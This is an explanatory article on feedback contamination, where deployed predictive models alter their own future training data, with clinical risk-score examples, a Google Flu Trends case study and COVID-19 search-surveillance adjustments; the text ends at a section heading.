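# Feedback contamination: when a deployed model learns from data its own outputs have changed

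## What feedback contamination is and how it differs from ordinary drift

A predictive model uses past records to make estimates about new cases, such as a patient's chance of deteriorating, a borrower's chance of default, or the time a visitor will spend on a video. Because the world changes, operators usually retrain the model at least once, fitting it again on newer records and deploying the result. By the time those records exist, people have been acting on the model's earlier estimates, and their actions have changed some of what the records contain.

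Feedback contamination is the part of a model's later training data that differs from what it would have been if nobody had deployed the model. Researchers study the underlying effect as performativity, a prediction's power to change the data or outcome it is about. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) writes that "the model moves the data" and gives examples including election polls, credit scores, traffic estimates and chatbots. Weather forecasts are the usual counterexample, since a forecast of rain has no effect on the rain.

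The definition compares the real data with the data that would have existed if the model's outputs had not influenced them, so nobody can find contamination by examining the records alone. The same table of records could be clean at one hospital and badly contaminated at another, depending on how the data were produced.

### How an output gets back into the data

In a feedback loop, the model produces an output, somebody acts on it, the action changes either the world or only the record of it, the operator retrains on those records, and the new model produces another output for somebody to act on. If any step is missing, there is no loop. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, point out that a decision's effect on an outcome forms a loop only if someone then reuses that outcome, for instance as training data. A hospital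 that installs a risk score without updating it changes its patients' outcomes but does not create a loop. It does accumulate exposed records, meaning records of cases in which the model's output could have influenced what happened or what staff wrote down, and the first retraining will take them all in at once.

Pagan and colleagues sorted the feedback loops they found in 24 papers into five types, according to which part of the decision process the output disturbs. Four routes are enough to trace how a model's outputs change its data.

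A model's output can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, so the bank charges a higher interest rate. The larger repayments make default more likely. If the applicant defaults, the bank's data will include a default that the model may have helped cause.

A model's output can also determine which cases anyone observes. A hiring model gets data only on the people the firm hired, a lending model only on the people who got loans, and a policing model only on crime in the neighbourhoods that officers patrolled. Sometimes people remove themselves, as when speakers with a foreign accent give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them. The assistant's training data then comes from everyone else. In a toy simulation by Pagan and colleagues, users left a platform when it had nothing to recommend to them, and newcomers tended to resemble the users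 who remained. The less interested of two groups shrank from 504 users in 1,000 to 89.

A model's outputs can also change the behaviour that the system measures. How long people watch a video depends partly on how good it is, which is a stable signal, meaning a part of the outcome that stays the same whichever model is running. But it also depends on how prominently the platform displayed the video, and the platform displays what its model expects people to watch. People may also adjust on purpose. A student who learns the admission rule can study harder, and the new record then accurately reflects a change in the student. The student can instead pay for test coaching that raises the score and little else, which makes the record misleading. Pagan and colleagues concede that these two cases are often hard to tell apart.

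Finally, the output may go directly into the database as data. Hospitals now use language models to draft clinical notes. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes how the text stays in the health record through later visits and datasets, and how the absence of disease becomes a statistical norm when developers train new models on that text.

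Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested the part of this route in which a model reads what another model wrote. Using records of 300 hospital admissions from before the era of language models, they had one model add an unsupported, hedged diagnosis to an existing note and had other models summarise the stay. The main summarising model repeated the planted diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. Standard quality scores showed no detectable change. A clinician who reviewed 24 of the planted diagnoses thought only 14 were genuine examples of the error. Seven of those 14 appeared in the summaries, and the clinician rated five of the seven as likely to lead to needless tests or altered treatment. The researchers did not retrain a model, so the experiment shows an error passing from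 one document to the next but does not show how much of it a retrained model would learn.

The same thing is happening on the open web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, a share that had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. For any one model, only the pages that exist because of that model count as feedback contamination, though learning from the text of other companies' models poses much the same problem.

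These routes can operate in any combination. A lender's decisions, for example, can affect whether borrowers repay, what their credit scores are, whose repayment the lender sees and who applies the next year.

### Self-fulfilling and self-negating loops

The loop's effect on the data depends on whether the action pushes the outcome towards the prediction (a self-fulfilling loop) or away from it (a self-negating loop). A recommender creates a self-fulfilling loop when users click on items because it ranks them highly. A traffic app creates a self-negating loop when drivers follow it onto the quick road and jam it.

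*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a self-fulfilling prediction. A hospital reserves ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. Its model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant. The patient goes without ECMO and dies, as do others like them. After retraining on those deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save similar patients, but the hospital would have no new evidence of this because it no longer gives them ECMO.

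Mertens (2024) argues in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* that a self-fulfilling prediction is troubling because it comes true, so no error signal ever appears. If doctors withdraw treatment because a patient is predicted to die, nobody can tell afterwards whether the prediction was right or caused the death, even if the patient would have died anyway.

Accuracy checks can make this worse. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a cancer centre that cuts back on palliative radiotherapy by reserving it for the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment because they tend to die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiation. The centre has therefore withdrawn the therapy from the people it was helping. The survival gap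 between patients with fast-growing and slow-growing tumours widens, and the model distinguishes the two groups as well as before, or better.

Self-negating loops have the opposite effect, making a model look wrong because people acted on its predictions. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, blood pressure does not fall, and the model appears to have overstated the risk. More effective treatment therefore makes the model look less accurate. Preventing the predicted outcome is often the reason for making the prediction. Mertens gives the example of a woman who tests positive for a BRCA mutation and has a double mastectomy, so the predicted breast cancer does not develop. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes US school districts that predict which students are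 unlikely to graduate so that they can spend money on helping them graduate.

van Amsterdam and colleagues push the thought to an uncomfortable conclusion about calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In the setting they analyse, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for deciding on treatment: if the old probabilities still hold, using the model changed nothing.

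Many writers call these loops positive and negative, which can be confusing because engineers use "positive" for feedback that amplifies, while others use it for feedback they approve of. The ECMO loop is positive only in the engineers' sense. Self-negating loops are also commonly called "self-defeating". *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) defines a loop as self-fulfilling if a triggering prediction makes similar cases more likely to appear later, and as self-defeating if it makes them less likely. A false alarm triggers the loop as readily as a correct one, because the trigger is the prediction and not the true label.

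### A hundred patients

Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients and correctly puts their risk of deteriorating at 60%. Under usual care, 60 of them would deteriorate. This is their untreated outcome, meaning what would happen without the action that the alarm prompts. Staff treat 80 of the 100, chosen without regard to risk, and treatment halves those patients' risk.

| Group | Patients | Would deteriorate under usual care | Actually deteriorate |
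|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 80 | 48 | 24 |
| Not treated | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| All flagged | 100 | 60 | 36 |

The hospital records 36 events instead of 60. The count is correct, and 24 people avoided deterioration, but their missing events contaminate the data. A model retrained on these records, with no information about who received treatment, learns that patients like these deteriorate 36% of the time. This is below the hospital's 50% alarm threshold, so the new model does not trigger the alarm, staff go back to usual care, and the next 100 such patients suffer 60 events.

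Both models fitted their training data perfectly, but both were wrong once in use. The old model predicted 60% when the hospital observed 36%, and the new one predicted 36% when the hospital observed 60%. Retraining again on the latest batch alone brings the alarm back and restarts the cycle. Keeping the old records in the training set slows the cycle but does not stop it. Pooling the original 100 patients with the treated 100 gives 96 events in 200, or 48%, which is still under the threshold. Adding one more untreated batch raises the pooled rate to 52%, and the alarm returns.

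The swing can also occur with other numbers. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed risk scores where higher scores prompt stronger intervention and each new score is fitted only to the newest data. They proved that successive scores can settle down or end in a stable oscillation between two values, depending on how strongly the interventions respond to the score and how well they work. Even a score that settles is a problem, because it predicts risk after its own effect. They illustrate this with flu vaccination, which makes flu look like a small risk when it is widespread, so a naive update would suggest that people no longer need vaccinating.

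The example makes the true risk easier to estimate than it would usually be, because it assumes that staff ignored risk when choosing whom to treat. The 20 untreated patients therefore still deteriorate at the true rate, 12 in 20, and a hospital that logged its treatments could recover the 60%. Real clinicians tend to treat the sickest patients. If 54 of the 60 patients who would deteriorate without treatment had been among the 80 treated, only 6 of the 20 untreated patients would have deteriorated, and the hospital would have estimated the risk at 30%.

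### Drift, poisoning and outside reactions

Drift is any change over time in the data a model receives, whatever the cause. Most causes are ordinary and can occur without a model running. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists changing patient populations, standards of care and measurement procedures among them, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a new X-ray machine whose images look different from the old one's.

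Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, distinguish external drift from internal drift, which a deployed model causes. An ageing population causes external drift, while a triage system that changes which patients turn up causes internal drift. Both change the mix of patients without changing the link between symptoms and disease, so an auditor cannot tell which has occurred from the statistical shape of the change.

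Contamination is roughly the internal share of drift, but drift is measured against past data, while contamination is measured against the data that would exist without the model. If the hospital above had kept its old model and continued to treat 80 in every 100, it would have recorded 36 events in every batch. A drift detector comparing one batch with the next would have found no change, even though 24 events were missing from each. The usual remedies differ even more. Operators respond to drift by retraining on recent data, which is the data Liley and colleagues describe as "contaminated by interventions based on existing scores".

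Feedback contamination also differs from data poisoning, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Feedback contamination needs no adversary, and the nurses in the example were doing their jobs well. The EU's AI Act also separates the two. On the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 covers "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations" in high-risk systems that keep learning after release, while paragraph 5 lists data poisoning among the attacks that such systems must withstand. A loan applicant who opens extra credit lines to raise their credit score is a borderline case. Their records count as contamination because they are gaming a decision about themselves and are not trying to alter the training set.

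Disease surveillance also blurs the distinction between feedback contamination and ordinary drift. A system that estimates flu from search queries relies on people searching when they are ill. An alarming news report can lead healthy people to search too, as some observers suspected when Google Flu Trends went wrong, and a change in testing policy can alter case counts while the amount of illness stays the same. The system's own output can also shift the data if people read its estimate and react. All these changes cause the same measurement problem, because the records no longer track the amount of illness. The remedy in each case starts with a reference measurement that does not depend on behaviour the model can change.

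Only the reaction to the system's own output is feedback in the strict sense. The news report would still send people searching if the system were switched off, so those searches are drift by the definition above. But if the news report was about the system's estimate, the searches it prompted count as contamination, because the system's output led to them through the journalists.

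## Google Flu Trends: how a surveillance model was misled by changed searching

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate how much flu was circulating in the United States from Google searches. The official figures came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collects weekly reports from a network of doctors' practices and clinics called ILINet. These reports give the share of visits that are for influenza-like illness (ILI), meaning fever with a cough or sore throat. The CDC's figures appeared one to two weeks late, while Flu Trends estimated the same share with a delay of about a day.

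### How the model worked

Google's engineers started with weekly counts of the 50 million most common US search queries, each divided by the total number of searches in the same place and week. They tested every query on its own to see how closely it followed the CDC's figures in nine regions. They then ranked the queries, and chose the number of top-ranked queries whose combined total best predicted data they had held back. This left 45 queries and a model with a single input:

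$$\operatorname{logit}(I) = \alpha \operatorname{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon$$

Here $I$ is the share of doctor visits that are for ILI, $Q$ is the share of all searches that use one of the chosen queries, $\varepsilon$ is the error, and $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ is the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The engineers estimated the coefficient $\alpha$ from 1,152 data points (128 weeks in each of nine regions). Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures over 42 later weeks per region, which they had not used in the fitting.

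The equation assumes that a given share of flu searches always corresponds to the same share of doctor visits for flu. It counts a search by someone with a fever the same as a search by a healthy person who has just read about fevers. The designers warned from the start that searches by worried but healthy people might inflate the estimates in a pandemic.

The engineers also left weeks outside the annual flu season out of the training data, because the CDC published no figures for them, so the model was fitted only to seasonal flu. Queries about high-school basketball, which Americans play in the same months, reached the top 100 but not the final 45.

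### The first wave of swine flu

A new H1N1 strain, soon known as swine flu, tested the model when it spread through the United States in April 2009. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, found that the model's correlation with the official data fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 in the first wave (dated in the study from the end of March to the start of August). The study left out the two weeks with the heaviest news coverage, so the coverage in those weeks cannot explain the low correlation.

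The model's estimates were too low. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, measured the size of each epidemic by adding up how far influenza-like illness (ILI) rose above its expected baseline each week. By this measure, Flu Trends detected 3% of the excess illness in the official national data for spring 2009. In New York City, where the wave was larger than any other flu epidemic of the decade, ILI reached 14.3% of emergency-department visits, but the original model's estimate for New York peaked at 1.4%.

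Yet Olson and colleagues also report a very good national fit for the same wave, with an $R^2$ (the square of the correlation) of 0.91. They kept the two weeks that Cook and colleagues dropped, which probably accounts for much of the difference, since one large jump shared by both series can dominate a correlation. More importantly, correlation ignores scale. A model that turned every ten-point rise in illness into a one-point rise would correlate perfectly with actual illness but still miss an epidemic. For this reason, Olson and colleagues recommend judging such systems by how well they estimate when an epidemic starts, when it peaks and how large it is.

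The shortfall came from a change in what people searched for. Queries about complications of flu, such as the misspelled "pnumonia", made up 42% of the original model's search volume. Before the pandemic, searches for symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia closely followed doctor visits. During the pandemic they fell well short of those visits, while searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the official figures. Cook and colleagues suggest that the time of year may have contributed, because people who fall ill in summer may use different words from those who fall ill in winter.

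Searches for names of the disease surged in the early months of the pandemic, but they made up only about 1% of the search volume the original model counted, so its estimates were too low despite widespread news coverage. The effect of publicity on a search-based model depends on which queries the model counts.

### Doctor visits changed too

The official figures also depend on behaviour, because ILINet counts ill people only if they see a doctor. Cook and colleagues suggest that this behaviour changed during the pandemic, and put the proportion of outpatient visits due to ILI at 61% in the first wave and 43% in the second.

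Both numbers describe how likely ill people were to see a doctor. They can't be shares of doctor visits, since ILI peaked at 7.7% of visits that autumn. The 43% matches a telephone survey reported in CDC's *Information on 2009 H1N1 impact by Race and Ethnicity* (2010), in which 43% of people with a recent flu-like illness had sought care for it.

The 61% looks high. Cook and colleagues cite a survey for this point, *Influenza-like illness in the community during the emergence of 2009 pandemic influenza* (Reed, Angulo and colleagues, 2011), which found that half of adults with such an illness in April 2009 sought care. A technical appendix to *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009* gives 52% for adults and 55% for members of their households in May, and 58% for students at a Delaware university that had an outbreak. It also gives a figure of 42%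 for 2007. These figures are all self-reported, but together they suggest that care-seeking rose from a little over 40% to between 50% and 58%, then fell back by the autumn.

A change of this size would raise the official count by 28% even if the number of ill people stayed the same. Out of 1,000 ill people, doctors would see 430 if 43% sought care and 550 if 55% did.

In England the shift misled officials about the shape of the epidemic. They had assumed that the share of ill people seeking care rose from 30% to 50% when the government opened a phone and internet flu service in July 2009. For *Using an online survey of healthcare-seeking behaviour* (2011), Brooks-Pollock, Tilston and colleagues asked volunteers each week about their symptoms and found that the share fell from 43% to 32% over the epidemic. Correcting for this, they estimated that the autumn wave was 45% larger than officials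 had thought and that cases had peaked in October rather than July. The exact percentages are uncertain because the volunteers chose to take part and included few older people. But the revised curve fits the deaths better, since 80% of them occurred in the autumn wave.

ILINet is therefore only an approximate reference measurement for Flu Trends. It does not depend on searches, but it does depend on people's decisions to see a doctor, which the same headlines can influence. Olson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their "ground truth" and point out that they were testing whether Flu Trends could match doctor visits, not whether it could measure infections.

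### The refit and the years of overestimates

Google replaced the model on 24 September 2009. The engineers kept the old training data, added the official figures from 29 March to 13 September 2009, and made rarer queries eligible for inclusion. The new model used about 160 queries, only 11 of which had been in the old one.

| Share of the model's search volume | Original model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
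| Flu complications and their symptoms | 48% | 17% |
| General and specific flu symptoms | 8% | 69% |
| Queries containing the word "flu" | 2% | 38% |

The rows overlap because the first two group queries by topic and the third counts a word. The refit raised the correlation for the first wave from 0.29 to 0.945, but most of those weeks were now in the training data, so the improvement shows only that the new queries could fit a wave the engineers had already seen. The autumn wave was a fairer test, and the correlation there was 0.985, although according to Olson and colleagues the model captured only 74% of the official excess.

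Google's own accounts differ on how often it updated the models. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google updated them every year and would continue to do so. Two years later, Copeland, Romano and colleagues, also writing for Google, said in *Google Disease Trends* that there had been one update since launch, and that the company had skipped the annual ones because the 2009 model was performing well. The later account is almost certainly right, because it covers the whole period and matches the chart in Winstein's *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity* (2013), which marks a single change of algorithm between the launch and January 2013. The 2009 model ran for four years until Google revised it in autumn 2013.

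Flu Trends worked reasonably well for a while. Then, from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013, its estimates were above the CDC's in 100 of 108 weeks. Few people noticed during the mild winter of 2011–12. In the first week of 2012, the CDC reported 1.74% and Flu Trends estimated 2.86%, which was about 64% too high but a gap of little more than one percentage point. The next winter was more severe, and the gap became obvious. The table gives ILI as a percentage of doctor visits, using Copeland and colleagues' figures. The last two columns give estimates from models that Google tried afterwards.

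| Week starting | CDC | Flu Trends | Same method, refitted on 2003–2012 | Elastic Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07 | 7.90 | 6.17 | 5.26 |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65 | 8.62 | 6.38 | 5.15 |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33 | 10.11 | 7.62 | 6.20 |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52 | 10.56 | 8.21 | 5.82 |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22 | 9.41 | 7.44 | 5.39 |

The often-repeated figure of "more than double" is for the week of 13 January, when the Flu Trends estimates peaked. At the official peak three weeks earlier, the estimate was 30% too high. The error then grew because the estimates kept rising after visits to doctors had begun to fall.

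### News, search suggestions and a poor fit

Copeland and colleagues hypothesized that the model erred because heavy news coverage of a bad flu season led worried people to search. The model already had "spike detectors", which removed sudden jumps in a query's traffic. But the engineers had designed them for bursts of three to seven days, the usual length of a news-driven spike, so they did not remove a surge that lasted all season.

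The timing in January 2013 fits this account well. New York state declared a public health emergency on the weekend when the model's worst week began, and the official figures had by then been well below their peak for two weeks. But news does not easily explain the previous winter, when the proportional error was already large. In *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) call the evidence for the news explanation "tenuous". They point out that Google's chart of news volume against error seems to include news only from 2010 onwards, which leaves out the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic. The 2009 model did relatively well in both periods, although coverage was probably at least as heavy.

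That last objection is weaker than it looks, because the 2009 model was bound to do fairly well on the bird flu winter and the first months of the pandemic, which were in its training data. The autumn of 2009 is better evidence that heavy coverage did not always cause overestimates, because the model followed the official curve closely even though those weeks were not in its training data.

Lazer and colleagues think that changes to Google's search engine were at least partly responsible. In June 2011 Google announced that it had begun suggesting additional searches, so someone looking up flu might see a suggestion to search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it announced that searches for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough" would return possible diagnoses, which could prompt people to look up how to tell a cold from flu. Each search prompted this way added to the volume of flu-related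 searches, even if no more people had flu. Google reported 86 changes to search in June and July 2012 alone, and Flu Trends could not adjust for any of them.

This explanation fits the long run of overestimates better than one winter's headlines do, because the run began about two months after the first announcement. Searches for flu treatments, and for the difference between a cold and flu, also rose and fell with the model's errors, which is some direct evidence for it. But Google never published its list of queries, so outsiders could not check whether the model used those searches. The correlation also fits the news explanation, because people frightened by the news might search for flu treatments without being prompted. Google could have settled the question by withholding the suggestions from a random share of users and comparing their searches with everyone else's, but no such comparison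 has been published.

These changes were drift for Flu Trends because its own estimates did not cause them, even though Google ran both Flu Trends and the system that suggests searches. That system, however, bases its suggestions largely on what other people have searched for, so once users click on them, its later data include searches that it prompted.

Overfitting is a third possible explanation. With 50 million candidate queries and 1,152 data points, some queries will match the flu curve by chance or because they follow winter. Testing the model on a held-out flu season offers little protection, because a query that only tracks winter will pass. Overfitting explains well why the model barely detected the out-of-season flu in 2009. It explains less well why the model's later estimates were nearly always too high, since chance matches could cause errors in either direction.

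Google's own experiments, shown in the last two columns of the table, help to separate these causes. Refitting the model on data up to 2012 would have cut the estimate for the week of 13 January from 10.56% to 8.21%, removing about two-fifths of the error. Part of the error therefore arose because Google had gone too long without updating the model. But the refitted model's estimate was still more than 3.5 percentage points too high.

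The Elastic Net model did better, at 5.82%. It uses a form of regression that gives each query its own weight and shrinks the weights that contribute little. The production model added all its queries together, so a surge in one popular query could raise the total by itself. Elastic Net's better result suggests that Google's way of combining queries made the error worse, whatever caused the extra searching. The evidence supports a mixture of causes, and nobody outside Google has had the data to say how much each contributed.

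### Did the system mislead itself?

Google may have retrained its model during a panic and so built the panic's effect on searching into the model. The timing fits, and so does the new query mix. The refit raised the share of volume from queries containing "flu" from 2% to 38%, and a healthy person alarmed by the news seems more likely to type something containing "flu" than "symptoms of bronchitis".

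But nobody has shown that the refit caused the later errors. That would require running the 2008 model on the winters of 2011 to 2013 to see whether its estimates were also too high, and nobody has published such a run. The low estimates in autumn 2009 are also evidence against the simplest explanation, that the refit calibrated the model to spring 2009, when people were unusually ready to see a doctor. By that autumn they were less ready to do so, and a model calibrated that way should have given estimates that were too high.

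Duclos (2019), in *Algorithmic futures*, makes the stronger claim that the published estimates added to the alarm. In this account, journalists reported Google's record-breaking numbers, readers searched, and the searches pushed the numbers higher. If correct, this would make Flu Trends a case of feedback contamination in the strict sense. Journalists did report the estimates, and Duclos cites headlines from that winter about Google's flu chart. But nobody has measured how many searches those stories prompted, separately from the searches prompted by other flu coverage or by flu itself.

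One incident shows that publicity about Flu Trends could affect its inputs. When the system launched, the *New York Times* printed one of the queries the model used, and Copeland and colleagues report that traffic on that query rose immediately. They give no figures and do not say whether the flu estimates changed. Google kept the other queries secret to prevent this from happening again, which is also why outside researchers could not work out what went wrong.

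Google did not retrain the model during the winter of 2012–13, so if Duclos is right about that season, the extra searches would have distorted the model's estimates without changing what it had learned.

### What two-week-old data could fix

Flu Trends was meant to be faster than the CDC, so it is fair to compare it with a projection from the CDC's latest published figures. The projection was more accurate. On data kept out of the fitting, Flu Trends had a mean absolute error (the average size of the miss) of 0.486 percentage points, compared with 0.311 for a model that used only the delayed CDC figures and the time of year. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, less than half that of Flu Trends alone.

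Lazer and colleagues write the combined model like this:

$$F_t = a + b_1 G_t + b_2 F_{t-2} + b_3 (G_{t-2} - F_{t-2}) + b_4 (G_{t-3} - F_{t-3}) + s_t$$

Here $F_t$ is the official figure for week $t$, $G_t$ is the Flu Trends estimate, and $s_t$ is an adjustment for the week of the year. The terms in brackets are Flu Trends' errors two and three weeks earlier, which are known by the time anyone needs the new estimate.

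The method works because Flu Trends' errors persisted. If its estimate was too high two weeks ago, it was probably still too high, so the recent error can be used to correct the current estimate. Even a crude version would have helped in January 2013. Flu Trends was 3.97 points too high on 30 December. Subtracting that from the estimate for 13 January gives 6.59%. This removes two-thirds of the error, though the result is still above the official 4.52%. A week later the same subtraction gives 3.63%, against an official 4.22%. The real model estimates how much of each past error to subtract. It also uses the official figures directly, and the searches add information about the most recent two weeks.

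The correction works without anyone knowing why searches changed, because the effects of headlines and search suggestions both appear as a gap between the estimate and the official figure. But it comes two weeks late, so it cannot catch the start of a sudden scare. It also pulls the estimate towards the number of doctor visits, so the estimate picks up any change in how readily people see a doctor.

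Other researchers built the official figures into their models. Santillana and co-authors (2014) proposed a system that reselects its queries and refits every week as new CDC data arrive. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* describes a model that combines searches with past flu levels and the season. It outperformed every earlier tracker based on Google searches, including the latest version of Flu Trends. Weekly refitting would be risky for the hospital in the earlier example, because its alarms changed the outcomes it would retrain on. It is much safer here because the outcomes come from doctors' reports, which the search model probably does little to influence.

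Google's 2013 revision used Elastic Net and gave certain queries less weight when a separate measure of flu coverage in the news was high. In the few weeks for which both versions' estimates are available, the revised ones were about 12% lower. In the following season, the revised model's estimates were still above the CDC's in 23 of 31 weeks, and its peak was about 30% too high. Lazer and colleagues questioned whether the new model tracked flu any better or just gave lower numbers. They also warned that giving searches less weight during heavy news coverage could hide a real epidemic, because coverage tends to be heaviest during one.

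Over its first 30 weeks, the revised model had a mean absolute error of 0.211, which was not significantly better than that of a forecast based on the official figure from two weeks earlier. Adding the official data and the model's recent errors cut the error to 0.085. Thirty weeks of national data were too few to establish this improvement, but it was statistically significant when Lazer and colleagues pooled the results from ten regions.

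Google closed Flu Trends on 20 August 2015. Other researchers went on using searches to track disease, including COVID-19.

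## Other surveillance data changed by news and by the public-health response

COVID-19 was a harder test of search data than most flu seasons. Google's engineers had years of doctors' reports to fit their flu model to, but in early 2020 nobody had a reliable count of infections, and the disease dominated the news in most countries. Publicity can also distort records unrelated to searching, such as reports of drug side effects. Health authorities can also change a disease count by changing whom they test.

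### News and symptom searches

Loss of smell and taste looked like promising search terms for tracking COVID-19 because they are more specific to it than a cough or a fever. The public knew little about the link until 16 March 2020, when the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* published an interview with the German virologist Hendrik Streeck that media around the world then cited. *Assessment of the Impact of Media Coverage on COVID-19–Related Google Trends Data* (Sousa-Pinto, Anto and colleagues, 2020) examined searches in 17 countries. Searches for loss of smell began to rise in the week of the interview in ten countries, a week later in five, and earlier in Italy and Switzerland.

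These countries were at very different stages of the epidemic. By 15 March France had confirmed 81 cases per million people and Brazil about one, yet searches rose sharply in both in the same week. Of eight countries that Sousa-Pinto and colleagues studied in more detail, Italy was the only one where searches peaked in the week with the most new cases. The researchers conclude that the searches followed the news more closely than the epidemic.

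In their data from before the interview, however, daily searches for the two symptoms correlated with new cases in several countries. Up to 15 March, the correlation was 0.80 in Italy, 0.74 in the United Kingdom, 0.57 in Spain and 0.55 in France, but close to zero in Germany, the United States and Brazil. Most of the countries with a clear correlation also had the most illness, as one would expect if ill people were doing the searching. This is weak evidence, since any two quantities that both rise for several weeks will correlate, but it suggests that the same query could track illness fairly well one week and newspaper coverage the next.

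Searches for more common symptoms are even harder to interpret. *Online behavioural patterns for Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) in the United Kingdom* (Walker and Sulyok, 2020) found that British searches for "cough" and "temperature" peaked on 16 March and best matched confirmed cases about 20 days later. The government told people to avoid social contact that same day, and Walker and Sulyok think announcements and media coverage are a more likely cause of the peak than people looking up their symptoms well before they were ill enough to get a test. Routine testing of suspected cases had slowed from 13 March, so the searches and the case count used to check them both changed within four days.

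### Discounting searches by the amount of news

Lampos, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *Tracking COVID-19 using online search*, tried to subtract the effect of the news. They had no trustworthy case counts to train a model on, so they built a daily score from searches about 19 symptoms, weighting each symptom by how often it occurred in a survey of 381 early British patients. They also included searches that named the disease. They assumed the score $g$ was the sum of searches by infected people and searches by people who were merely concerned, and wanted to estimate $\gamma$, the infected people's share.

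For each day they fitted two forecasting models to the previous 56 days. One used only the search scores of the two days before:

$$g_t = w_1 g_{t-1} + w_2 g_{t-2} + b_1$$

The other added $m$, the proportion of news articles that were about COVID-19, for the same day and the two days before:

$$g_t = b_2 + w_1 g_{t-1} + w_2 g_{t-2} + v_0 m_t + v_1 m_{t-1} + v_2 m_{t-2}$$

They fitted the weights separately in each model, then used both models to forecast the next day's score and compared the errors. If the news did not improve the forecast, they assumed it had not affected searching and left the score unchanged. If it did, they set $\gamma$ to the error of the model with news divided by the error of the model without it. For example, if the forecast misses by 5 points without news and by 4 points with it, $\gamma$ is 0.8 and a search score of 50 becomes 40. Because a single day's ratio is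 erratic, they smoothed $\gamma$ over seven days.

Across eight countries, the adjustment lowered the score by an average of 16.4% in the two weeks on either side of its peak and by 3.3% at other times. The adjusted score best matched confirmed cases 16.7 days later. Without the adjustment, the lead was 1.7 days longer, so a little of the apparent early warning may have come from public concern that rose before infections did.

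The ratio of two forecasting errors is a rough stand-in for the share of searches that come from infected people. It measures whether news helps predict the next day's searches, and news can do that for reasons unrelated to worry. If every search comes from someone who is ill, and journalists write more as hospitals fill up, coverage and searches will rise together. The news may well improve the forecast, and the method will then remove part of a signal that came entirely from illness. The risk is greatest around a peak, as Lazer and colleagues warned about Google's similar adjustment for flu. The method can also remove too little. If a constant number of healthy people search every day out of worry, the previous days' scores already predict those searches, so adding the news doesn't improve the forecast and the searches stay in the score.

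Searches can also rise before the volume of news coverage does. *Understanding Health Communication Through Google Trends and News Coverage for COVID-19* (Ming, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compared the two in eight English-speaking countries and found that searches for the disease ran 0 to 17 days ahead of coverage. The longest gap tested was 17 days, so the true maximum may be higher. The result does not prove that ill people made the early searches, because one early story can prompt many people to search before most outlets have covered the subject.

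Daily data are also too coarse to show whether news coverage drives searches or searches drive coverage. Ricotta, Lawler and colleagues (2026), in *Search Interest in Alleged COVID-19 Treatments During the Pandemic*, found that heavier news coverage of hydroxychloroquine was associated with 21.3% more searches for it on the same day, while heavier searching was associated with 30.4% more coverage. They conclude that the news influenced searches more than searches influenced the news. The hydroxychloroquine figures do not obviously support this, and the two percentages use different scales, so comparing them is not very informative.

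Lampos and colleagues had some outside evidence for their adjustment. English doctors were swabbing patients, many of whom had no COVID-19 symptoms, and the proportion who tested positive had a correlation of 0.816 with the original score and 0.855 with the adjusted one. A model trained on Italy's searches and confirmed cases had a higher correlation with that proportion, 0.954. To apply it to England, the researchers replaced each Italian query with an English one about the same kind of symptom. The Italian data therefore determined which searches tracked illness, but peculiarities of Italian testing also affected the model.

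Public Health England put the unadjusted and adjusted scores in its weekly surveillance reports while only hospital patients could get tested. Officials read them alongside other data and expected changes to appear in searches first. That is a sensible way to use a signal of uncertain quality, because if a rise were misleading, officials would soon see no matching rise in the other data.

Ricotta and colleagues cite an estimate that AI answered 1% of search queries related to COVID-19 in 2024 and more than 66% in 2025. They expect this change to affect what search volume measures, but they have no data on whether it has changed how people search.

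### A drug scare in New Zealand

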